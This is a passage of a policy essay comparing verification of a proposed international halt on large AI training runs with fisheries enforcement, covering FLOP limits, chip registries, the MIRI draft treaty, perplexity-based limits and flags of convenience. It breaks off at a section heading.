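# Verifying a halt on large AI training runs: what fisheries enforcement teaches

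## What has to be verified, and why compare it with fishing

A halt on large AI training runs would be an agreement among governments that nobody will train an AI model above a stated size, and verifying it would mean checking whether the parties comply. No such halt exists, so people who design verification schemes borrow from other fields, often from nuclear arms control. Fisheries enforcement is another field they could draw on. For decades, authorities have policed closed areas and moratoria (outright bans on fishing a stock) against operators who fake their positions, change their country of registration and falsify their logs, and researchers have measured how well the policing worked.

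Fishing also resembles AI in that its main equipment, unlike a nuclear weapon, is legal to own. A fishing vessel or a chip that trains AI models may spend most of the year in lawful use, so a verifier has to find out what the owner is doing with it, not just whether the owner has it.

### Training runs and the hardware behind them

This kind of AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run is the computation that produces the weights or substantially improves them. In the basic version, a computer goes through trillions of fragments of text, compares the model's prediction of each fragment with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests.

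Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition. One such operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per fragment of text, of which 2 make the guess and 4 work out the corrections. Inference needs only the first 2. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below the largest runs of 2026.

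AI chips are processors built for this arithmetic. A common unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate the example run needs about 174,000 chip-days, which is 17 days on 10,000 chips or nearly six months on 1,000. The chips sit in data centres, which supply power, cooling and the fast network links that let thousands of chips work on one model. The important quantity for a verifier is chips multiplied by time, because a small site can also complete a large run if it has long enough.

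The *Summary* of research on verifying AI agreements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the usual reasons for building a ban around hardware. MIRI holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and it wants such an agreement. The most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs, so the amount of computation is a useful though imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The chips are specialised physical objects that come through a supply chain with very few routes. Code and data have neither property, since anyone with a copy can make another. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres aren't used to train AI, and it considers most ordinary processors too weak to need monitoring for now.

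The proxy gets worse with time. As training methods improve, developers need fewer FLOP to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed ceiling lets through more capable models each year, and the list of chips worth tracking grows. A second weakness exists from the start, because most chips that perform inference can also train. A halt that lets people keep using existing models must therefore leave in place much of the hardware that a forbidden run would need, and somebody has to check the owner's claim that it is all doing inference. Checking what computation registered chips are performing is called workload verification.

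### Confirming that nothing is happening

The verifier has to show that no forbidden training run is taking place. Finding a run settles the question, but finding none is evidence of compliance only to the extent that the search was likely to detect a run if there was one. That likelihood is called the detection probability. When it is low, an empty search provides almost no evidence of compliance, however many people took part.

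A forbidden run could escape notice in two ways. The owner could carry it out on chips the verifier knows about and pass it off as inference. Or the owner could use undeclared capacity, meaning chips or data centres missing from the register (the official list of chips, their owners and their locations). Even perfect monitoring of every registered building would not detect a run in an unregistered one.

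Secrecy makes close inspection difficult. A data centre may hold a company's code and weights, its customers' data, and perhaps military work, so an honest owner has good reasons to refuse full access, and a cheat would give the same reasons. MIRI therefore looks for methods that keep code, weights and training data hidden from the inspector. MIRI also notes that national regulators have an easier job, since domestic companies tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law. A verifier working between rival governments cannot count on the other side being cooperative or law-abiding.

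In late 2026 the governments that matter most were rivals. The AI companies had moved first. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September, though this was much less than a halt. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wanted to slow the improvement of models so that work on their risks could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He thought an international ban on a few plainly dangerous uses would be the most feasible deal, testing before release harder, and a "speed limit" on models that build their own successors harder still (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). By November he was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Lifland (2026),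 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagreed, arguing that the United States should pause at once and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted no slowdown at all, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Diplomacy produced less than the companies' statements might suggest. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On 9 November a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call, in which developers promised, among other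 things, mechanisms to shut models down, including during training. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, but neither the United States nor China. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks teeth. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to agree on a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). None of these steps sets a binding limit on training, but demand for verification already exists. In July, Fortune (2026) described a letter calling for the means to verify that a slowdown is really happening, and noted the long-held fear that a pause would give China the advantage.

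### How fishing is policed

Which country can enforce fishing rules against a vessel depends first on where the vessel is. A country controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast, where it issues licences, sets catch limits, and may board vessels and arrest offenders. The high seas beyond that line belong to nobody, and a vessel there is subject chiefly to its flag State, the country where it is registered. Owners choose their flag, and some choose a flag of convenience, which means registration in a country with weak ties to the owner and weak control over the vessel.

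Countries that fish the same high-seas stocks have set up regional fisheries organisations, such as the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas. Members agree on catch limits and closures and keep lists of authorised vessels, but the rules bind only those who join. This gap is why the official term for the problem is illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing. Illegal fishing breaks a rule that applies to the vessel, and unreported fishing hides or misstates the catch. Unregulated fishing includes fishing by vessels whose flag State never accepted the rules and by vessels with no nationality. A data centre in a country that stayed out of a halt would be in much the same position, because it could openly carry out training runs that other countries had promised to stop.

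Two tracking systems cover much of the industrial fleet. AIS is a radio transponder, designed to prevent collisions, that publicly broadcasts a vessel's identity and position. A crew can switch it off or feed it a false position. VMS reports to the authorities, who usually keep the data confidential. Satellite images can reveal a ship that has stopped broadcasting. A vessel missing from public tracking data is called a dark vessel, but it isn't necessarily breaking the law, since many small boats carry no AIS.

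Observers and inspectors collect information that the trackers miss. Observers sail on some vessels and record what comes up in the nets. In harbour, inspectors compare the fish in the hold with the paperwork. Under an international treaty, the Port State Measures Agreement, a country can refuse entry or services to a foreign vessel it suspects of illegal fishing. These checks and refusals, known as port State measures, are effective because a ship must eventually unload and refuel.

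Few countries can afford all of this at once. The environmental news site Mongabay describes how Palau, which has a vast ocean territory and little money for patrols, has analysts flag suspicious vessel tracks from satellite data, checks those tracks against permits, and inspects vessels mainly when they come into port. Indonesia's enforcement in the mid-2010s was more public. Its fisheries ministry used vessel tracking to find incursions, prosecuted a handful of prominent cases and sank the boats it had seized. Illegal fishing reportedly fell in several regions, and some domestic stocks showed signs of recovery. Mongabay credits the perception that violators would be found and punished. That is plausible, but the ministry used all three measures at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the improvement.

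### What corresponds to what

The table pairs the parts of fisheries control with their nearest counterparts in a halt.

| At sea | Under a halt | Where the likeness is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel | AI chip | A ship is visible from above; a chip fits in a box, and one building holds thousands |
| Flag | Jurisdiction over the chip | The owner, the building and the remote user may each be in a different country |
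| Transponder | Location check on the chip | A vessel's track can reveal fishing; a chip stays put whether it trains or not |
| Port | Chip supply chain | A vessel keeps coming back to port; a chip may pass through the supply chain once |
| Observer | Inspector at the data centre | Fish on a deck are plain to see; racks of chips look the same during training and inference |

The third row matters because analysts can often tell from a ship's speed and course that it is dragging a net, but even a chip's exact location doesn't show what it is computing. AI verifiers therefore have to verify workloads as well as track chips, while tracking a ship already gives fisheries enforcers a rough check on what it is doing.

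AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is optimistic about the last row. It proposes inspectors who work beside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand, and it compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison may be fair for a declared site with a good inspector, but it assumes that the controller knows where the runways are. When inspectors don't know where a site is, the dark vessel is a better comparison.

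### Why a halt tolerates less cheating

A fish stock grows back, so a fisheries regime has a margin for error that a halt on training runs may lack. In the simplest textbook model, a stock of size B grows each year by rB(1 − B/K), where K is the size it would reach with no fishing and r is its growth rate when fish are scarce. Growth is fastest at half of K, where it equals rK/4, the largest catch the stock can sustain. If poachers take a fifth of that amount every year during a moratorium, setting growth equal to catch shows that the stock settles at about 95% of K. If they take half, it settles at about 85%. Even under the lighter poaching, however, a stock that starts below roughly 5% of K keeps shrinking. Real fish stocks are more complicated, but the model fits what Mongabay reports of marine reserves, where even light monitoring can bring measurable recovery within a few years.

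A halt has no equivalent of a fish stock's growth term. A completed run produces weights that the owner can use, copy and distribute without going through a port. Other developers' compliance doesn't offset a violation either. A fish stock gets most of the benefit of a moratorium when nine fishers in ten obey it, but when nine developers in ten obey a halt, the tenth may still build exactly the model it was meant to prevent.

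The harm from one violation would depend on its size and on what the signatories wanted the agreement to achieve. A run slightly over the limit probably yields a slightly better model, so a limit set far below the dangerous level could allow for several such runs. Amodei compares limits on AI with the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. A few hidden missiles do not upset that balance, but a halt meant to stop anyone from building a model that its makers cannot control leaves much less room for violations.

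Repetition also favours the fisheries officer, because someone who lives by poaching must keep going out. If each illegal trip independently carries a 20% chance of detection, ten trips carry an 89% chance of at least one detection (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A government that wants a single secret model needs only one successful training run, which at the same rate carries a 20% chance of detection. This overstates the contrast somewhat, because a large run lasts for weeks or months and first requires chips, a building and power, and obtaining any of these could expose the project. But inspectors have to discover the run before the weights exist, whereas proof of last year's poaching still supports a fine and the loss of a licence.

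The likely violators also differ. Fishing has thousands of small repeat offenders, and Mongabay's observation that fishers "respond to perceived risk" is about people with boats to pay off, who can be ruined by a fine or the seizure of a vessel. A halt would face a few large actors with the money to conceal what they do. Some would be governments that might value a secret model above any penalty another country could impose. A lax flag State ignores poaching by its vessels, but under a halt the state itself might be the violator, with its own officials helping to mislead the inspectors. Fisheries evidence on whether a tracker or a port check finds violations should therefore carry over better than evidence on whether fines deter them. The small number of actors does help the verifier in one respect, because a few hundred inspectors spread over the largest owners of chips could watch each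 owner far more closely than any fisheries agency watches a boat.

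## Writing a ban that can be checked

The wording of the ban determines what those inspectors look for. A promise to keep every training run below a stated number of FLOP is better than a promise not to build dangerous AI, which gives them nothing to measure. From a FLOP limit, they can estimate roughly how many chips a violation would need and for how long. The ban on large driftnets can be checked in a similar way, since an inspector can measure a net against the 2.5-kilometre limit. The parties also have to choose the level, the exemptions, the start date and the rule for revising the text. Fishing bans show how a poor choice can let operators carry on without breaking any rule.

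### How many chips, and for how long

An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ per day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is a month on 1,000 chips or five years on 16.

The most detailed proposal for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty from MIRI that sets its limit at exactly this level. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need two years to reach it, not five, assuming the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and gets 50% of peak performance. A verifier should probably plan for two years, since anyone hiding a run has good reason to tune the software. The draft also prevents disputes over what counts as an operation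 by counting the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by using less precise numbers.

The text also has to define a single run. Otherwise a developer could stop just below the limit, save the weights and start a "new" run from them. The draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, meaning further training of a model that has already been through its main run, and it counts all training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. As worded, this limit applies to each post-training run, so a developer could reach any total by splitting the training into successive runs, unless the parties add up all the runs on the same model.

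### Where to draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only four specify a compute level. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest. *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence from 10²⁵. The table converts these levels into time on H100s at 40% of peak.

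| Size of run (FLOP) | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Role in the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes | Monitoring starts (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10²³ | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes | Ban on post-training (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 1 month | 7 hours | Ban (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10²⁵ | 50 years | 9.5 months | 3 days | Ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues); licence (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) |
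| 10²⁷ | 5,000 years | 79 years | 9.5 months | Ban (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) |

A high limit is much easier to police than a low one. Nobody can complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under a year without something like 100,000 H100s, which need a very large building and electricity supply. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs a hundredth of the chips and a tenth of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first, well before monitoring known chips.

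The two proposals with the highest limits partly make up for this by also capping computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would allow no system faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, roughly the peak of 10,000 H100s. At that speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes at least three years. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, so the same run could finish in about four months. A speed cap gives inspectors time to notice a run in progress, and they can check compliance by counting chips, without knowing what the chips compute.

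The case for a low limit is that nobody knows how large a run has to be before the resulting model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit FLOP and leave a wide margin. This puts some existing models over the limit. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download the weights of many such models, so the draft doesn't try to stop people from using them and limits only how much anyone may retrain them.

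### What the MIRI draft would set up

The draft leaves runs below 10²² FLOP alone and bans those above 10²⁴. For runs in between, a developer must report the run beforehand and give an international technical body supervised access to the code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

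Most of the remaining articles are meant to make those limits enforceable. Countries would have 120 days to move all but the smallest clusters of chips into declared facilities, where inspectors would continuously monitor their use. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If a country suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers would get asylum. The draft permits sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, after sanctions and diplomacy.

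One of the draft's definitions presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would therefore have to show only that a run was too large, and wouldn't have to prove what the developer wanted from it, which is much harder.

The voting rules look weaker, because an executive council, at first just the United States and China, has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence agencies to make up for this. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on paper, because a member has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. However, no member has ever requested one (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

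### Exemptions and the whaling precedent

The technical body could also exempt whole activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and let them exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Countries probably won't sign without some exemptions. The history of whaling suggests that who grants them matters a great deal.

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, starting with the 1985–86 season. But the 1946 whaling convention lets any member government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, with whatever limits and conditions it thinks fit, and requires permit holders to process the carcasses. Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987 and killed hundreds of whales in most years, and the meat was sold. Japan reported these catches openly, unlike the Soviet fleets that had concealed their illegal ones. An observer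 on deck could have counted every whale correctly without establishing a violation.

In 2014 the International Court of Justice settled the dispute over purpose, ruling by 12 votes to 4 that Japan had not issued the permits for its second Antarctic whaling programme "for purposes of scientific research". The judges compared the programme's design and sample sizes with its stated aims, and noted that it had killed about 3,600 minke whales but produced little published research. Japan started a smaller programme the next year, then left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

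The MIRI draft avoids the worst of this, because a country can't exempt itself. The technical body decides, and any member of the executive council can veto the decision. But the draft's list of exemptions is open-ended, since it includes other activities that the body's director deems safe. A large model trained on medical literature may learn much besides medicine. A safer exemption would have its own FLOP ceiling and require tests of the finished model, so that inspectors never have to argue about what the developer intended.

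### Better algorithms and the case for restricting research

Even a ban with no exemptions becomes less effective if training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP when governments sign the ban would take 10²⁴ a little over six years later. A month-long run that needs 1,000 chips would need 37 after three years. Progress is also uneven. According to the same research, a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, produced a sevenfold saving.

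The parties could lower the limit each year to keep pace, but after about four years the limit would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²², which 16 chips can reach in under three weeks. Verification would soon extend to ordinary people's computers. The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread a run across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

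Scher's later paper lists 28 candidate mechanisms for checking this. Eight are aimed at covert projects and include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations. Twelve, such as resident auditors and AI systems that screen code for forbidden methods, apply to organisations that have declared themselves. Another five check what declared chips are doing, and the last three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some aren't ready to use, and five of the 28, such as public statements by leaders, are not really verification.

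The hardware evidence is discouraging. Scher reports a study that found about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work using less than the equivalent of 8 H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. The draft agreement deliberately leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. Some of the other half should be easier to catch, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to run large experiments to find out whether they work at that scale.

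Targeting researchers may work better here than targeting chips. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and guesses that criminalising the work would cut effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the yearly gain would drop from threefold to about 12%, and the six years in the example above would become more than sixty. Progress would probably slow less, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. The estimate also covers only human researchers, whom the threat of prison can deter. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and copies of a model are harder to find than a laboratory full of people.

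### Limiting perplexity instead

Another way to deal with improving algorithms is to limit the result of training instead of the computation used. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested this in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a metric that developers could share. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

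According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, those are perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (Davidmanheim quotes the full passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). He wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

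The attraction is that a better algorithm which saves computation doesn't loosen the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who thinks it much better than compute alone for this reason. OpenAI's figures also suggest that any fixed FLOP limit could date quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. (A loss curve can't show how much of this came from better methods and how much from bigger runs.)

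Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The main one is that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general index of capability. The first two scores are from The Rupture Brief and the third is from Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. If developers can't improve the earlier stage, they will put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

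Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a rough measure of how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true at the leading companies, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a perplexity limit would at best halve the pace of improvement.

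Comparing companies is an easier problem to solve. Each company measures its loss on its own code and splits text into fragments differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more fragments per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per fragment even if its model predicts whole words no better. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix both problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily build such a test (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

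Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A developer under a perplexity limit wants its model to look worse than it is, which is easy to arrange. In their example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to rule out subtler versions of this trick. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as a first standard that developers could improve later.

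Inspectors can measure perplexity only if they have the model, which is the decisive weakness of a perplexity limit in a halt between rival governments. They can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and the length of the run, before it starts and without seeing any weights, and they can do the same for a suspicious building. Perplexity could still be useful inside declared facilities, where an unexpectedly low reading from a permitted run would be a sign that methods had improved and the FLOP limit needed lowering.

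### Changing the limit later

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can propose a new FLOP limit, but the United States and China can each veto it. The veto stops either country from loosening the limit alone, but it also lets either block a tighter one. In an emergency, the body's director can change the limit immediately for 30 days. Review conferences take place every three years. Over that time, on the historical trend, the models allowed under a fixed limit improve as much as if developers had 27 times the computation.

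The countries that fished for pollock in the central Bering Sea wrote a rule that works even when they disagree. In the area of high seas enclosed by American and Russian waters, their fleets caught about 1.4 million tonnes in 1989 but about 10,000 in 1992, by which time the stock had collapsed. Six countries signed a convention in 1994. If they cannot agree on a catch limit for the year, a formula sets it, and the limit is zero whenever the estimated stock is below 1.67 million tonnes. The fishery therefore stayed closed for decades without any country having to win an annual vote to keep it closed.

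A halt could also use a default, such as cutting the FLOP limit to a third of its previous level each year unless the parties agree otherwise. That would hold the permitted level of ability roughly steady, but the limit would eventually be too low for inspectors to find violators. The pollock formula doesn't have this problem, because a survey ship can estimate a small stock about as well as a large one. However, the pollock convention came after the collapse, when countries had little left to lose by signing, and the stock did not recover enough to reopen the fishery.

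The Central Arctic Ocean agreement shows the advantage of acting earlier. In 2018 nine countries and the European Union agreed not to start commercial fishing in about 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas, most of it under ice, until they had the science and the rules to manage it. The ban took effect in 2021 for an initial 16 years and then renews every five years unless a party objects. No fleet was working there, so no one had to give up an income, and a vessel found fishing commercially can't claim to be part of a lawful fishery.

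A limit above the largest training run anyone has attempted would have the advantage that no company would lose a product. However, the chips would remain in heavy lawful use, which is a disadvantage. A limit of 10²⁴ is more like closing a busy fishing ground, where boat owners lobby against the closure.

### What an announced start date would do

Closing a busy fishing ground also gives people a reason to fish more before the ban starts. Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, which is about the size of California, to commercial fishing on 1 January 2015, well over a year after word of the plan got out. McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, used satellite tracking to compare fishing there with fishing in an area that was to stay open. Fishing effort in the future reserve more than doubled once it was earmarked for closure. By the time the ban began, the extra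 fishing had set the reserve back by the equivalent of a year and a half of the fishing that the ban was meant to prevent.

AI developers would have a stronger motive than fishers to rush before a ban takes effect. Fish are soon sold, but a model finished before the deadline stays useful for years, and competitors can't legally train a better one. With six months' notice, a company with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 600 times the limit in the MIRI draft, and the halt would then start with more dangerous models already trained.

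The rush might be smaller than the one in the Phoenix Islands in one respect. Vessels can come from elsewhere in the Pacific within days, whereas the supply of AI chips is more or less fixed over a few months. Companies could devote more chips to training only by diverting them from serving customers or running experiments. They would probably do that for a last permitted run, but a company that already trains on half its chips can't do much more than double the number it trains on.

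Governments could reduce the incentive to train large models before a ban takes effect by backdating the limit to the day talks became public. Any model over the limit finished after that day would be illegal to use. Governments would then need reliable evidence of when each run took place, even for runs that happened before inspectors arrived. Stopping without notice is technically possible, at least for a willing company. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, which OpenAI said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

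A second gap follows the start date, because the ban in the MIRI draft binds at once but countries have 120 days to declare their chips. In that time, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues consider having countries declare their largest data centres first, within ten days, and then work down to smaller ones. That would cover the most dangerous sites sooner, but they acknowledge that it gives states more opportunity to hide the rest.

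### Whether such a ban is feasible, or worth having

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but expected it to become less so over time, partly because it controls training far more tightly than inference. When they wrote, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much just by running. If models can do that, enforcing a halt means policing what people ask them to do, which is more invasive and much harder to check. Given what Scher now expects of automated research, a ban on training alone probably adds less safety than it would have in 2025.

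If the chips stay in place, a country that renounced the agreement could pass the 10²⁴ limit in seven hours on 100,000 H100s. Reaching superintelligence would presumably take far longer, but the other parties would still have little time to respond. Destroying the chips and closing the factories might give them a decade or more, though people would lose everything they now use AI for. The draft keeps the chips and relies on inspection and the threat of force.

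Other objections would stand even if verification worked perfectly. Under the draft, countries would forgo useful models, the United States would give up its lead, companies would expose their secrets to foreign inspectors, and researchers would be put under surveillance that an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of abuse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, but for those who don't, such as people who regard AI as an ordinary technology, the surveillance is a certain harm with little benefit to justify it.

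The same disagreement probably explains much of the thousandfold spread in the proposed limits. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP with no restrictions on research would be cheaper, easier to check and easier to sign. But if training efficiency kept improving at its historical rate, within three years a developer could use a permitted run to train a model that would have taken nearly 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the day of signing.

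## Registering chips and owners, and dealing with flags of convenience

Whichever limit the parties choose, inspectors can apply it only to chips they know about, so they first need a list. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. Fisheries authorities have kept lists of vessels for decades, and they have learned that some cheats do register, but under a false name, a convenient nationality or someone else's ownership.

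### Building the first register

Most existing chips would enter the register when their owners declare how many they have, of what type and in which building. Inspectors can visit those buildings and count the chips, but this checks only what the owners declared. If a company bought 100,000 chips and declared 90,000, even a perfect count of the declared chips would miss the other 10,000.

The verifier therefore needs the manufacturers' records as well. It can take the number of chips made and subtract those still unsold, those that owners have declared, and those that owners can prove they destroyed, to find how many are missing. Proof of destruction matters because chips fail and owners replace them, so a cheat could easily claim that hidden chips had been scrapped. Something similar happens in fishing. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (Le Billon, Ladefoged and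 Sumaila, 2026) mentions boats that went back to sea after their owners had supposedly taken them out of service.

Matching sales to declarations requires an identity number that stays with the chip when it changes hands. Chips have an advantage over ships, which have only a number on the hull. An H100 leaves the factory with a secret cryptographic key fixed in its circuits, and Nvidia can certify the matching public key, so an inspector can test whether a chip is the one the owner says it is. But the test works only if the owner switches the chip on and lets the inspector query it, and not every AI chip has such a key.

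The last entry is the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the chips and profits from them, even if the invoice names someone else. In fishing, this has been the hardest entry to get right.

### Changing flag, name and owner

An owner can change a vessel's name, radio call sign, flag and registered owner with paperwork. Fishing vessels did not have to carry a permanent number in 2013, when Pew Charitable Trusts' *New 'Most Wanted' List from INTERPOL Targets Illegal Fishing* described one ship, the *Snake*, that had used 12 names, seven call signs and eight flags.

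International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag State but doesn't define one, which leaves room for flags of convenience. The International Transport Workers' Federation lists 35 of them, according to *Threats of Longline Fishing to Global Albatross Diversity*. Owners who use these flags escape catch limits and also pay less in taxes and labour costs.

Global Fishing Watch's *Scientific study fuses multiple data sources to advance global understanding* summarises a 2023 study in which Park and colleagues measured how often vessels change flag. They matched ten years of AIS positions with more than 40 public registries and reconstructed the histories of 35,000 fishing and support vessels. Dialogue Earth's *Study sheds light on murky world of reflagging* reports that only 3% of the fishing vessels had changed flag in that time, compared with 28% of the support vessels.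 Support vessels bring fuel out and carry fish back, so one with an unclear identity can serve many fishing boats.

The 3% figure is probably too low for the vessels that matter most. Small boats rarely carry AIS, and a crew that broadcasts a false identity makes its vessel harder to match with any registry. But most changes of flag are lawful, as when an owner sells a ship abroad, so a change justifies little more than a closer look.

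The flag changes were also concentrated. They involved 116 States, but about a fifth of those States accounted for some 80% of the changes, and many took place in a few busy ports such as Las Palmas and Busan. The new flag often had no connection to the port, so a vessel could move from one country's register to another's without visiting either country. Enforcers could in principle reach most of this reflagging by putting pressure on two dozen registries, although owners would then have a reason to look for new ones.

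A country can't solve the problem just by banning foreign owners. Ghana forbids foreign ownership of trawlers that fly its flag. Le Billon and colleagues report that Chinese companies still control many of these trawlers through Ghanaian front companies, and estimate that this costs Ghana $14.4 million to $23.7 million a year in lost licence fees and penalties.

Patient researchers can often find a ship's real owner. In *Who owns reefer vessels?*, Bengtsson, Jouffray and colleagues (2024) used public records and commercial shipping databases to identify the beneficial owners of all but 16 of 569 refrigerated cargo ships that collect fish at sea. The ships' flags were a poor guide to where the owners were based. Panama's flag flew on 189 of the ships, but only one owner was based in Panama, and that owner's ship was registered in Togo. None of the 48 Greek-owned ships flew the Greek flag.

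### The *Thunder*

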